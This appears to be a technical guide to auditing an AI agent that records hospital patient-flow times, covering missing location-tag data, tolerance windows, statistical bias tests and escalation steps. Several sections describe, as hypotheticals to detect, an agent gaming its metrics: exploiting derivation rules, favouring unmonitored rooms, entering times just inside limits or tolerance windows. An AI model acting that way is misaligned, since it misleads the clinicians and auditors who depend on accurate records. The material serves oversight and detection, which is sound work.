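An agent can also benefit from a rule without changing it. Under the "tag returned" rule, sending patients to a discharge lounge shortens the recorded turnaround by the time they spend waiting there. Using the lounge may be a good idea because it frees beds sooner, but the agent would also get credit for the waiting time. None of the hospitals in these studies had an agent that could do this, so we don't know how often it would happen. Hiding the rule from the agent probably wouldn't help much, since anyone who tunes the agent on its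 scores could accidentally teach it the same habit. Recording the departure when the tag leaves the room is better, because the agent then gets no extra credit for time in the lounge.

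## Handling missing tags and coverage gaps

A derivation rule needs pings, but a patient's tag sometimes stops sending them. She may have gone home or pulled a blanket over the tag, or its battery may be flat. If the hospital treats every gap as a departure, it will blame the flow agent for errors caused by the tags. If it ignores gaps, it will judge the agent only where the equipment works well.

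*Staff and Facility Utilization in Direct Patient Transfer* (Moreira, Furnica and colleagues, 2021) gives an unusually full account of its missing data. At Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, staff put infrared wristbands on 281 patients with suspected stroke. The system picked up 242 of them, but only 177 (63 percent of the 281) had a usable record. In 8.3 percent of cases, too much of the route was missing, for example because a blanket covered the tag. Another 5.7 percent arrived while the system was down. In 5.3 percent, the tag seems to have been on a nurse, since it was repeatedly in the CT control room. In 2.3 percent, the tag data didn't match the handwritten log. The study gives no cause for the 39 patients the system never picked up.

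Those percentages leave out everyone who never got a wristband. The stroke team received about 350 patients a year by ambulance, or roughly 500 over the 17 months of the study. Some patients refused to take part, and only about two-thirds of the team's staff could enroll patients. Routine tagging doesn't need a research consent form and should reach more people, but a hospital still has to count the patients it didn't tag.

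### What each kind of silence looks like

| Cause | Typical trace | What helps to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient never tagged | No pings at all for a patient on the ward | Log of issued tags, wristband check |
| Tag removed, for example for a bath | Tag stays still while the patient moves around | Bed sensor, monitor or porter's record |
| Tag left behind | An implausibly long stay in one room | Empty bed, or the next patient's tag in the same place |
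| Tag taken home | Last ping at an exit, then nothing | Exit receiver, or the tag's return at a later appointment |
| Battery dead | One tag stops for good, often after low-battery warnings | Battery reports, other tags in the room |
| Signal blocked | One tag stops, then resumes in the same room | Other tags in the room |
| Receiver down | Every tag in the area stops at once | Receiver's health signal, reference tag |
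| Area not covered | Every tag disappears at the same doorway | Coverage map, test walk with a tag |

A health signal is a short message that a receiver sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. Technicians fix a reference tag to a wall, where a working receiver should always detect it. Suppose the receiver in a two-bed room stops detecting a patient's tag. If it stops detecting the reference tag and her neighbor's tag in the same minute, the receiver has probably failed. If it still detects both, either her tag has a problem or she has left the room.

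Some gaps between tag reports are normal. The Karolinska tags reported every few seconds while moving, but only every five minutes once they had been still for a while, so a four-minute gap did not indicate missing data. *Quantifying Spatial Shadow Zones and Their Association With Hospital Falls*, a study of ultra-wideband tags in an acute care unit, excluded periods of tag inactivity before calculating how much data was missing. An auditor should check such periods before excluding them, because a tag left on a bedside table is also inactive.

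A tag left behind may keep transmitting for hours. In *Use of a Real-Time Locating System to Assess Internal Medicine Resident Location*, Rosen, Bertram and colleagues (2022) tracked 43 trainee doctors at Johns Hopkins for a year. They reclassified a stay as "other or unknown" if it lasted more than 300 minutes in a workroom, 10 minutes or more in an elevator or connecting hallway, or more than 180 minutes anywhere else. Typically, the doctor had left the badge in a workroom or covered it with a coat.

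Time limits like these don't work on a ward, where patients stay in one room for days. They are also risky in an emergency department. *A local operational definition of pediatric emergency department overcrowding* notes that a very long recorded stay may reflect real strain or a visit that nobody closed, so its researchers repeated their analysis with the excluded records included.

Location data alone often can't explain a gap. *Contact Observations from an Intensive Care Unit* reports that the researchers handed out the badges themselves and still couldn't tell whether a worker had taken one off or left the unit. Logs from other devices can help, but they need checking too. In the wearable-monitor data from Huang and colleagues, about 10 percent of patients had overlapping recordings, probably because staff had reassigned devices.

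### Why people stop wearing tags

Many gaps come from how a hospital organizes its work. Craighead, Bowen and colleagues, in *Tracking Technology Lessons Learned in Two Health Care Sites*, put wrist tags on 17 patients in long-term care at a veterans hospital in Florida. Nurses took the tags off for baths and often didn't put them back on. Patients who went out with their families, or into the adjoining hospital, rarely came back with a tag. Training sessions made the problem worse, apparently because nurses concluded the project was only research.

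Two policy changes helped. Patients kept their tags on in the bath after the team sealed the cases with petroleum jelly, and staff collected the tag when a patient left the grounds and put it back on when she checked in again. A research nurse also visited three times a week to look for untagged patients. All five nurses in the trial wore their tags throughout, attached to the name badges they already had to wear.

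*Evaluation of Real-Time Location Systems in Their Hospital Contexts* (2012) suggests that such problems were common. Over three years, its researchers observed location systems in 23 US hospitals and held 80 interviews with staff and vendors. They found that most of the systems performed below standard, and that the hospitals' buildings and organization created serious obstacles. The best use they saw was tracking equipment, but even that required coverage of the whole hospital and one department in charge, preferably materials management or biomedical engineering. The study is old, and its abstract gives no rate of missing data. Its advice on which department should be in charge still suits a hospital that is checking an agent, because neither department is usually judged on bed turnaround.

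*Tracking the social dimensions of RFID systems in hospitals* reports that the upkeep tends to fall to nurses when it has no clear owner, and that nurses also worried about surveillance. That worry can end a project. Kamel Boulos and Berry describe a London hospital that issued nurses with badges in 2001 so that they could call for help if attacked. Management could also have used the system to see how long nurses took to answer calls. The nurses refused to wear the badges, and the hospital never used the system.

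Tag loss is easier to prevent. Choi and colleagues put a beacon detector with an audible alarm at the hospital gate in Uganda, and staff lost no beacons during the study.

### How much a silence proves

Suppose that by noon, 30 percent of the patients with discharge orders have left. When a patient has left, her tag is silent 95 percent of the time. The other 5 percent covers cases such as a tag still reporting from the bedside table. On a well-covered ward, a tag is silent only 5 percent of the time while its patient is still there. If a tag is silent at noon, the probability that its patient has left is

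(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89.

On a badly covered ward, where tags are silent 40 percent of the time with the patient present, the same calculation gives

(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 0.50.

Out of 1,000 such patients on the second ward, 285 would have no tag signal because they had left, and 280 would have no signal while still in their rooms. A missing signal therefore raises the probability that a patient has left from 30 percent to about 50 percent, which is far too weak as evidence to support or overrule anyone's entry.

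A hospital can measure its own rate of missing tag readings, whether it is 5 or 40 percent, by taking periods when another source shows that the patient is present, such as a bedside monitor recording a plausible pulse, and counting how often the tag gives no reading.

The starting figure of 30 percent must not come from the agent. If the agent records a departure on the badly covered ward and an analyst therefore starts from 90 percent, the lack of tag readings raises the probability to about 96 percent. That looks like confirmation, even though nearly all of the confidence came from the entry the hospital was trying to check.

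### Filling short gaps

Readers sometimes miss a working tag even in a covered room. *Adaptive Cleaning for RFID Data Streams* (Jeffery, Garofalakis and Franklin, 2006) reports that readers of passive tags often detect only 60 to 70 percent of the tags near them. The usual remedy is a smoothing window, in which software counts a tag as present if a reader has detected it at least once in a set number of recent checks, such as the last ten. A longer window leaves fewer false gaps, but it also takes longer to show that a patient has left her room.

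Their method, called SMURF, sets the window separately for each tag. If p is the chance of detecting the tag at each check, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing it throughout the window, the window needs at least

ln(1/δ) ÷ p

checks. Take a system that checks every ten seconds, with δ at 1 percent. A tag that it detects half the time needs 4.6 ÷ 0.5 = 9.2, so ten checks, or 100 seconds. A tag that it detects one time in ten needs 47 checks, or nearly eight minutes. Simple smoothing could therefore show the second patient in her room for almost eight minutes after she left.

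SMURF reduces this delay by looking for a sudden shortage of readings. If each check has a 50 percent chance of detecting the tag, ten checks should produce five detections on average, with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.6. If the count is more than two standard deviations below that average, which here means one detection or none, SMURF treats the tag as having left and halves the window. When the signal is too weak for the current window, SMURF lengthens it by two checks at a time.

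In a test with a real tag moving at various speeds, SMURF averaged 0.05 errors per check. Fixed windows of two and five checks each averaged 0.06, a window of ten averaged 0.14, and one of 25 averaged 0.18. SMURF was only slightly more accurate than the best fixed window, but using it didn't require knowing in advance which window would be best.

The formula assumes that each miss is independent of the last. A blanket over the tag or a dead receiver breaks that assumption because every reading is missed while the tag is covered or the receiver is down. No smoothing window can distinguish a covered tag from an absent one, so smoothing is suitable only for gaps of seconds and perhaps a minute or two. The software should also mark the readings it fills in. Otherwise, an agent that correctly records a patient leaving her room at 12:20 could appear to be wrong because the smoothed data shows her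 there until 12:28.

### Three outcomes instead of two

Each of the agent's entries should end up with one of three results:

- **Confirmed:** an independent source detected the event at about the time the agent entered.
- **Contradicted:** an independent source detected the event at a clearly different time, or detected something that couldn't have happened if the entry were right.
- **Not observed:** no independent source could settle it.

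If the agent has no entry for a departure that the tags clearly recorded, that also counts as contradicted. When the agent has an entry but there is no matching tag record, the entry is contradicted if the tag was working and kept reporting from the patient's wrist, but the event counts as not observed if the tag was dead.

A silent tag alone always means "not observed", even on the well-covered ward where the patient has probably left. There is an 89 percent probability that she had left by noon, but this doesn't show whether she left at 11:40 or 11:55. The probability can still help staff choose which cases to check first.

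If the hospital can only mark the agent's entries as confirmed or contradicted, it has to choose one of those results even when the independent source recorded nothing. Equipment failures will then make the agent look more accurate if missing records count as confirmation, or less accurate if they count as contradiction. Before looking at the agent's entry, staff should also decide whether the source was working. Otherwise, they may be tempted to blame the receiver whenever the two disagree.

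*Movement Patterns of Laying Hens Across Production Stages* gives one of the clearest written rules for deciding whether to use a day's tag data. The study kept a day only if every section of the hen house met several conditions, including records in every hour from 4:00 to 20:00, at least 75 percent of the section's usual number of records, and at least 80 percent of its usual number of active antennas. It didn't separately verify that the hardware was running. A hospital would need reference tags to apply such a rule, since an empty room produces no patient pings. It should also keep the events from a day that fails the rule and mark them as not observed, rather than drop the day as the hen study did.

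### Reporting what nobody observed

If a hospital checks 200 departures on two wards in a week, it can find the lowest possible accuracy by counting every unobserved entry as wrong, and the highest by counting every one as right.

| | Departures | Confirmed | Contradicted | Not observed | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 100 | 92 | 4 | 4 | 92% | 96% |
| Ward B | 100 | 58 | 6 | 36 | 58% | 94% |
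| Both | 200 | 150 | 10 | 40 | 75% | 95% |

If the hospital left out the unobserved departures, it would report that 150 of 160 entries, or 94 percent, were right. That is close to the top of the possible range for the two wards combined, which is 75 to 95 percent. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from Ward B.

More evidence narrows the range. If porters' records and monitors can be used to check the agent's entries for 20 of Ward B's 36 unobserved cases, and 18 of those entries were right, the ward's range shrinks to between 76 and 92 percent.

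An average time needs one more assumption, about the size of the errors, because a wrong time could be wrong by any amount. If 160 turnarounds average 80 minutes by independent records, and the agent's own times for the other 40 average 70, the overall average is 78 minutes if the agent's times are right and 84 if each is 30 minutes too short. The hospital has to choose the 30-minute figure and justify it, perhaps from the largest errors it found in the turnarounds with independent records.

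The hospital should report the unobserved share by shift and patient group as well as by ward. In the Johns Hopkins data, "other or unknown" places made up 5.8 percent of the trainees' recorded time in the morning and 10.1 percent at night. Coverage also differs by patient group, as with the untagged children at the Valley Hospital.

How serious a data problem looks also depends on the unit of measurement. Rosen and colleagues thought the unrealistic stays in their data were unlikely to affect the findings because they made up only 0.5 percent of detections, but those stays accounted for 9.1 percent of the hours. *Continuous Temperature Monitoring via Wearable Devices for Fever or Infection Management*, a review of 26 hospital studies, found that some counted missing hours, others counted affected patients, and eight didn't mention missing data. For checking an agent, the useful figure is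 the share of milestones that no independent source observed. The total number of milestones should come from outside the agent's records, such as from a nightly headcount. Otherwise, the total will omit any departure that both the agent and the tags missed.

### Gaps that favor the agent

The bounds are valid whatever caused the gaps. A single estimate, such as the 94 percent above, is reliable only if the unobserved entries are about as accurate as the rest. That may not be true if the agent can influence which entries go unobserved.

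Air pollution monitoring is a good human example, because local governments run many of the monitors that regulators use to judge them. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether monitors stopped more often on days when the local government had issued a pollution alert based on its own forecast. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on those days. The paper examined more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters with similar behavior in 14 metropolitan areas.

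A hospital can run the same kind of test on its flow agent. The agent has the most to gain from a small error near ECAT's 240-minute boarding limit. Suppose it records boarding times between 220 and 240 minutes for 100 visits, and 30 of those visits have no independent departure time, compared with 48 of 400 other visits (12 percent). A difference that large would rarely arise by chance.

The difference could still have an innocent explanation. Perhaps boarding times bunch near the limit at night, when fewer staff are around to replace missing tags. The hospital should compare visits from the same ward and shift. If the difference remains, the hospital can look at what the agent did in the 30 cases, for example whether it ended the link between tag and patient early or kept choosing beds in rooms without a receiver.

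An agent could also benefit from gaps it didn't create. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study places where official monitors ran on a fixed schedule, one day in six, and found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Those were people responding to a published timetable, and no comparable study of flow agents seems to exist. But an agent that can read the coverage map, or one tuned only on scores from covered wards, could keep careful records only where the tags work. Hospitals can test for this by sending portable receivers, or an observer with a stopwatch, to the uncovered areas on days the agent can't predict.

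## Setting tolerance windows for mismatched times

When the flow agent and an independent source both record a departure, the two times will rarely be identical, so the hospital has to set a tolerance window, the largest difference it accepts without review. Any larger difference is a mismatch, and so is an event that appears in only one record. If the window is too narrow, staff will spend too much time investigating rounding and clock errors, but if it is too wide, the agent's real errors will go unnoticed.

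### How far ordinary entries are from the truth

In *Operational data integrity during electronic health record implementation in the ED*, Ward and colleagues (2013) measured the ordinary disagreement between electronic and observed times. Observers with stopwatches followed 260 patients through a suburban American emergency department, 122 in the four weeks before it switched to a new EHR and 138 in the four weeks after. The table gives the share of electronic times that differed from the observed time by more than 10 minutes.

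| Milestone | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Reached a bed | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Seen by a clinician | 25.2% | 26.7% |
| Decision to admit or discharge | 29.3% | 16.1% |
| Left the department | 19.2% | 14.6% |

These figures exclude the worst errors, which the researchers treated as missing data. For eight days after the launch, the system recorded every discharged patient as leaving at 23:59. It also gave 50 patients the same time for arriving and for reaching a bed. Both faults came from a conflict between upgrades to the EHR and the registration system. A faulty database query missed the records of another 18 patients, 13 percent of those observed after the launch, so they seemed to have no electronic record. The hospital's public performance reports had left out the same share of patients.

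The launch also changed the decision time for admitted patients from the moment the emergency physician decided to the moment the admitting physician completed the orders. This made the wait for a decision look longer and the wait after it look shorter, although no patient had moved any sooner.

Ward and colleagues chose a 10-minute window by judgment, since no standard existed and they wanted to ignore differences of a minute or two. That is reasonable for describing a department, but a hospital that may have to defend its window to the agent's vendor needs a better reason. It can set the window by adding up the errors from each known source.

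### Adding up the errors

Suppose a nurse enters a departure time and the hospital compares it with a location tag. The two can differ because their clocks disagree, because the location system registers the departure early or late, or because the nurse is busy and enters it from memory. Say the hospital has measured the standard deviation of each error as 1 minute for the clocks, 1.5 for the location system and 5 for the nurse. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

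√(1² + 1.5² + 5²) = √28.25 ≈ 5.3 minutes.

When errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, 95 percent of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. The window is therefore 1.96 × 5.3 ≈ 10.4 minutes, or about 10 minutes either way.

An agent that writes straight to the EHR has no typing delay, so only the equipment errors remain:

√(1² + 1.5²) = √3.25 ≈ 1.8 minutes,

and the window shrinks to 1.96 × 1.8 ≈ 3.5 minutes.

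A single window for both the nurses' and the agent's entries would work badly. At 3.5 minutes, about half of the nurses' ordinary entries would go to review. At 10 minutes, the agent could be eight minutes late every time and its entries would rarely be reviewed. Perfect clocks would narrow the agent's window from 3.5 minutes to 2.9, but the nurses' only from 10.4 to 10.2, because typing delay makes up nearly all of the nurses' error.

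Some agents learn of events from people. If an agent marks a bed as vacated only after a clerk sends a message, its entry includes the clerk's delay, and the wider window is fair for that entry. The hospital needs a log of the messages to identify these entries, because an agent that could label its own entries as "reported by staff" could choose the wider window for itself. The window should not allow for delays that start inside the agent, such as holding updates to send in batches, because the check is meant to detect them.

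For the same reason, the hospital shouldn't calculate the agent's window from past differences between the agent and the tags. If the agent has always been 12 minutes late, those differences would make 12 minutes look normal. The figures should come from tests that compare the equipment with an observer.

### When the errors aren't independent or normal

The formula assumes that the errors average zero, don't affect one another and roughly follow a bell curve. The hospital can subtract a known average error before applying the window.

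Errors that occur together can require a wider window. On a busy shift, for example, nurses may chart late and tags may go missing for the same reason. If the nurse's error and the location error tend to push the difference in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.5, the sum under the square root increases by 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 5 = 7.5. This raises the combined standard deviation to 6.0 minutes and the window to nearly 12 minutes.

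For times entered by people, the weakest assumption is that errors follow a bell curve. *Accuracy of staff-initiated emergency department tracking system timestamps* found that the errors weren't normally distributed, and the middle half of keyed times ran from about 31 minutes early to 3 minutes late. A symmetrical window doesn't suit errors like these. With a few hundred observed events, the hospital can skip the formula, sort the differences and use the range that holds the middle 95 percent, which might run from 40 minutes early to 12 minutes late.

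If a hospital has measured the errors separately, it can combine them by Monte Carlo simulation, one of the methods Goodwin and colleagues recommend for uncertain times. A program randomly picks one clock error, one location error and one typing delay from the measured values, adds them up, and repeats this 10,000 times. The window is the range containing the middle 95 percent of the totals, and this works whatever the distribution of the original errors. The program can draw all three errors from the same shift to preserve any link between them.

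The same budget can include rounding error. Goodwin and colleagues cite a study of 137 emergency departments in England and Wales that found many rounded admission and discharge times, especially where staff kept records by hand. Rounding to the nearest 5 minutes adds an error with a standard deviation of 5 ÷ √12 ≈ 1.4 minutes, which barely matters for times recorded by a nurse. An agent has no reason to round, so about a fifth of its times should end in 0 or 5. A much larger share suggests that it is estimating times or working to a schedule.

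Some location errors should be left out when setting the tolerance window. In the eye clinic that Musser and colleagues studied, the system recorded patients in the wrong place about a fifth of the time. A tag that appears in the wrong room can make a departure time wrong by hours, and a window wide enough to allow for that would accept almost any mismatch. The hospital should first use a second source to look for these cases, then apply the window to the remaining records.

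### An entry at 14:06

The patient in Room 12 left at 14:21:30, according to her tag data and the rule that ignores short absences. If the agent enters "vacated" at 14:06, the entry is 15 minutes 30 seconds early. That is more than four times the agent's window, and equipment error is not a believable explanation. The entry would also fall outside a nurse's window, though a nurse could more easily have made an honest mistake of that size.

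The bed was ready at 15:40, so the early departure entry lengthens the recorded turnaround from 78.5 minutes to 94. It also shortens the patient's recorded stay by about 15 minutes, so whether the error makes the agent look better or worse depends on which measure the hospital uses to judge it. The early entry could also have sent a cleaner to a room with a patient still in it.

The tag's earlier movements suggest a cause. The patient had stepped into the corridor for 50 seconds at 14:04:10, and an agent that reads live locations might have mistaken this for her departure. If the hospital had also used the first ping outside the room as the departure time, the two records would have differed by less than two minutes and the entry would have passed. A narrow window therefore does not protect against a bad rule for deriving times from tag data.

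### Small errors that all lean one way

A window applied to one event at a time can't detect a small, steady error. Suppose the agent records every departure 5 minutes early. With a 10-minute window, nearly all of its entries pass. The pattern appears when the hospital averages the signed differences, counting early entries as negative and late ones as positive. Over 40 discharges, even with the full 5.3-minute spread of the nurses' budget, the standard error of the average is

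5.3 ÷ √40 ≈ 0.84 minutes,

and a shift of 5 minutes is about six standard errors from zero. Chance would almost never produce that.

Six is slightly too generous, because clock error doesn't average out. If the location server runs a minute fast, it does so for all 40 discharges. Counting the clock error in full and averaging only the rest gives

√(1² + 27.25 ÷ 40) ≈ 1.3 minutes,

which puts the shift just under four standard errors from zero. That is still convincing evidence of a steady difference, but it doesn't show which record is wrong. Someone should test the clocks before blaming the agent.

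The 3.5-minute window would catch most entries that are 5 minutes early, but about 80 percent of entries that are 2 minutes early would still pass.

Ward and colleagues' data show a shift that a 10-minute window would miss. After the launch, the median recorded time of seeing a clinician went from 1 minute early to 4 minutes early, but the share of those times that were off by more than 10 minutes rose only from 25 to 27 percent.

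*Accuracy of staff-initiated emergency department tracking system timestamps* recommends reporting medians because a few extreme errors can distort a mean. One entry that is three hours late moves the mean of 40 entries by 4.5 minutes but barely changes the median. When checking an agent, however, the median can miss errors that affect many entries. If the agent enters a quarter of its departures 20 minutes late and the rest correctly, the mean shifts by 5 minutes but the median hardly moves. The hospital should calculate both separately for each ward and shift, so that opposite errors in different wards or shifts don't cancel out.

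With enough data, even harmless shifts become statistically significant. An EHR that cuts times to the whole minute records 12:20:45 as 12:20, which makes entries 30 seconds early on average. Over 400 of the agent's discharges, with a spread of 1.8 minutes and well-matched clocks, that 30-second shift is more than five standard errors. The hospital can add the half minute back, and it should decide in advance how large a shift it will ignore, perhaps one minute.

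People have produced one-sided errors on a large scale. *VHA Needs More Reliable Data* (2021) is an audit by the VA Office of Inspector General of emergency departments in the US health system for veterans. In Baltimore, the auditors found more than 14,700 edits to departure times in two years, affecting about 30 percent of visits. Every edit made the patient's stay look shorter, and the department's director had made nearly all of them. About 7,100 changed the time by exact multiples of 60 minutes, and about 3,700 brought the stay below the six-hour threshold. The auditors compared 30 of the director's edits with the patients' health records and found that 22 were unsupported and inappropriate.

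The health system already had four automatic checks on data quality, but none of them flagged the altered times. They covered things like whether the right doctor had entered the decision, not whether the times were plausible or who had changed them. Counting how many edits lengthened stays and how many shortened them would have been enough to raise suspicion, since honest corrections should lengthen some stays. The agency started reviewing edits every quarter, and by April 2021 it reported that no department was using the edit function on more than 0.1 percent of its records.

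Edits that move times by exactly 60 minutes can look like the error from a clock that nobody changed for daylight saving. The two are easy to distinguish if the hospital has kept the edit history. A wrong clock shifts every time it records until someone resets it, while edits affect only some visits and the history shows which account made them.

### Pile-ups just inside a limit

An agent or a person can also improve a score by changing only the cases near a limit. These changes may be too few to move the average, but they leave unusually many cases just inside the limit and unusually few just outside it.

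iTnews' *Canberra Hospital embroiled in data scandal* describes an audit that covered records up to April 2012 and found an unusually large number of patients leaving the emergency department exactly 240 minutes after arrival. Some records had been falsified, and the hospital had overstated its results for one group of patients by at least 19 percent. The auditors couldn't find the full extent because the system left no clear trail to separate real entries from false ones.

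However, a pile-up by itself doesn't prove that anyone entered a false time. England set a four-hour limit for emergency visits, and *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) found a spike in visits ending just before it. A visit was 2.5 times as likely to end in the last 10 minutes before the limit as in any other 10-minute period, according to NBER's summary of the research, *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. Gruber and colleagues estimate that the policy shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14 percent. False entries wouldn't reduce deaths, so if the estimate is right, much of the spike must have come from staff treating people sooner.

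Both causes can be present at once. The Queensland Audit Office's *Measuring emergency department patient wait time* (2021) revisits an earlier audit of the state's emergency departments that found spikes just before Australia's national four-hour target. It attributes the spikes partly to late data entry, records that staff could change without leaving a trace, and pressure to meet the target. But admissions to short-stay units also rose just before the limit, which suggests staff were really moving some patients, even if those patients didn't need to be there.

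In *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England*, Quinn, Bird and colleagues (2023) explain one formal statistical test for a pile-up at a limit. If nobody is aiming at the limit, the number of cases should change smoothly across it. The test fits a separate curve to the data on each side and measures the gap between the curves at the limit. The English standard requires that 92 percent of the patients on a hospital's waiting list have waited less than 18 weeks. In every year from 2015/16 to 2019/20, the researchers found a clear excess of hospitals that only just met this figure. The effect disappeared during the pandemic, when almost no hospital could reach the target. So if an agent's boarding times show no pile-up in a month when most patients wait six hours, that is no evidence about what the agent will do when the limit is within reach.

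A hospital can start with a much cruder test. Suppose the agent's records show 60 visits with boarding times of 231 to 240 minutes, which pass ECAT's boarding criterion, and 24 with times of 241 to 250 minutes, which fail it. Without any aiming for the 240-minute limit, the 84 visits should split roughly evenly between the two ranges, and the count in each would have a standard deviation of √(84 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.6. The 60 passing visits are almost four standard deviations above the expected 42.

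The hospital can then look up the independent departure times for the same 84 visits, which researchers with a single set of records can't do. If about 60 visits are also below the limit by those times, the agent probably hurried patients along, which may be good or bad for them but isn't a false record. If only 44 are below it, then 16 more visits passed by the agent's times than by the independent ones.

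Near a limit, differences well inside the tolerance window can matter. A visit with 242 minutes of boarding fails, but an end time entered 3 minutes early turns it into a pass without triggering a review. The hospital should list every visit that the two records put on opposite sides of a limit, however small the difference. Ordinary errors should move visits across the limit about equally in both directions. If 11 of 12 such visits favor the agent, the probability of at least that many doing so by chance is about 3 in 1,000.

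If someone tunes the agent to reduce mismatches, its entries may cluster just inside the tolerance window, which ends at 3.5 minutes late. Among 500 ordinary entries, about 11 should be between 3 and 3.5 minutes late and about 6 between 3.5 and 4. Finding 40 in the first group and none in the second would suggest that the agent has learned where the window ends.

People made the entries in all of these studies, and nobody seems to have published a comparable study of flow agents. The tests work the same way whoever makes the entries, but a hospital can't use these studies to predict how often an agent's entries will give a positive result.

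### Impossible sequences and unmatched events

Some errors are visible without an independent source. A patient can't reach the ward before leaving the emergency department, and a bed can't be ready before cleaning starts. Simple software can search for records that show these impossible sequences, and for values that repeat too often, such as the 32 departures at 23:59 that Ward and colleagues found.

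These rules need exceptions. In the veterans' hospitals, the auditors found 449,000 visits in which a doctor took on the patient before the nurse had recorded an urgency rating. About 70,500 of those patients were in the two most urgent groups, for whom skipping that step may be right. Ordinary timing error can also cause small reversals. If one tag record shows a patient leaving the emergency department at 17:00 and another shows her arriving on the ward at 16:58, each with an error of 1.8 minutes, the error in the gap has a standard deviation of about 2.5 minutes. A two-minute reversal over a short route may therefore be timing error, but a ten-minute reversal needs an explanation.

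An agent's records can also be in the right order and still be wrong. "Vacated" at 14:06 followed by a cleaning request at 14:07 is a valid sequence even if one of the records is inaccurate, so these checks can't replace a comparison with another source.

To find events that appear in only one record, the hospital first has to pair the two sets. It is better to pair records by patient and visit, looking for matches across several hours, and compare the times afterwards than to pair them using the tolerance window. If the software pairs only records within 3.5 minutes of each other, a departure recorded at 14:06 in one set and 14:21:30 in the other becomes two unmatched events instead of one large mismatch.

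Any records left unpaired still need a check on the query itself, given what happened to 13 percent of patients in Ward's study. An entry without a matching sensor record counts as a mismatch only if the sensor was working.

### A separate window for each milestone

Ward and colleagues' results show why one window won't suit every milestone, even when staff record the times. If the errors were normally distributed and centered on zero, their figures after the launch would imply a 95 percent window of about 9 minutes for arrivals, 13 for departures and 18 for seeing a clinician. The real errors probably weren't normally distributed, so these windows are rough guides at best, but their order makes sense. Arrival times are usually accurate, according to *Length of stay as quality indicator in emergency departments*, because staff enter insurance details and assess the patient's urgency at the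 time. Nobody has to stop and register a departure. Geers and colleagues point out that when a patient walks out, the time staff record is only the latest possible departure time, because it depends on somebody noticing. A window for those cases should allow much more for late entries than for early ones.

The agent has no such habits, so its windows depend mainly on the source on the other side of the comparison. Here is how they might look, with invented standard deviations:

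| Agent's entry | Compared with | Standard deviations | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient left room | Room-level tag | Clocks 1, location 1.5 | 3.5 minutes |
| Patient left ward | Tag that updates every 5 minutes | Clocks 1, location 1.5, updates 1.4 | 4.5 minutes, after correcting for the average delay between updates |
| Bed ready | Cleaner's button press | Clocks 1, cleaner's delay 5 | 10 minutes |

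The window in the last row is as wide as a nurse's because the check relies on a time recorded by a person. The agent might record to the second when it marked the bed as ready, but the hospital can't check that time more precisely than the cleaner's record allows.

Intervals need their own windows because they combine the errors from both ends. In Ward's study, after the launch, 3 percent of arrivals and 15 percent of departures were off by more than 10 minutes, compared with 22 percent of total stays. For an agent, an error of 1.8 minutes at each end gives a combined error of √(1.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.5 minutes and a window of 5 minutes. If the same two clocks time both ends, their offset cancels out, which leaves a combined error of √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 minutes and a window of about 4 minutes.

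A tolerance window can't resolve a difference in definitions. The patient with the broken hip boarded for 250 minutes measured from the decision to admit, or 235 measured from the bed request, and both figures are accurate. If an update changes which figure the EHR reports, as happened in Ward's department, every boarding time changes at once even though the agent behaves as before. The hospital should record the definition beside each window and set the window again whenever the definition changes.

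## Escalating mismatches and deciding which record counts

A difference outside the tolerance window shows that two records disagree, but not which one is wrong. The hospital has to find out, and decide which time to use in the meantime. It must act faster if the error could harm a patient.

### A bed shown empty with a patient in it

If the agent marks the bed in Room 12 as vacated at 14:06 while the patient is still there, the board shows a free bed, and a cleaner may arrive, followed by another patient. Because this is a safety risk, the software should block assignment of the bed and alert the ward as soon as a tag or bed sensor shows somebody in a bed listed as empty. A nurse can then resolve the mismatch by checking the bed. One source is enough to trigger the block, even if it is too unreliable to decide the agent's score, because blocking an empty bed for five minutes does little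 harm.

The departure of the patient with the broken hip is a scoring case. The agent recorded it at 12:40 and her tag left the room at 12:20, but she has gone home and no one is at risk, so the hospital can wait for better evidence. A bed shown as occupied when it is empty is less urgent than one shown as empty when it is occupied, but someone should still check it within about half an hour because another patient may be waiting for it.

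### Steps and time limits

There seems to be no published standard for handling these mismatches, so the limits below are only a starting point.

| Step | Trigger | Safety case | Scoring case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic recheck | Any mismatch | Runs alongside the alert to the ward | After one hour, and again overnight |
| Query to the ward | Any safety case, or a scoring case that survives the first recheck | Answer within 5 minutes, or the site manager gets a call | Answer by the end of the shift |
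| Review by someone outside the flow team | A confirmed safety error, or a scoring case still open after the overnight recheck | Same day | Within three working days |
| Suspension of the agent's write access | Repeated or one-sided errors | Immediately | Once the reviewer confirms the pattern |

The recheck is for late data, such as readings from a monitor that lost its connection for half an hour. If the new data bring the two times within the window, a fixed rule can close the mismatch and log the reason.

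The query should ask when the patient left without mentioning the time the agent recorded, because a busy nurse may just agree with the time she is given. It should also be sent soon, because late charting was much less accurate in the Wisconsin operating rooms.

Ambulance services already escalate delays this way when a hospital is slow to take over a patient. South East Coast Ambulance Service's *Clinical Handover and Transfer of Care Procedure* (2025) assigns a role to each stage. When two ambulances have waited more than 15 minutes, a dispatcher contacts the crew. When one has waited 30 minutes, a commander phones the hospital's site manager to ask what is causing the delay and when the ambulance will be free. At 45 minutes, a crew with a stable patient can move the patient to a hospital trolley or chair, inform the nurse in charge and leave. If the patient is unstable, the crew stays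 and a commander steps in. The procedure covers late handovers, not disputed records, but a hospital could copy its assigned roles and its separate rules for patients at risk.

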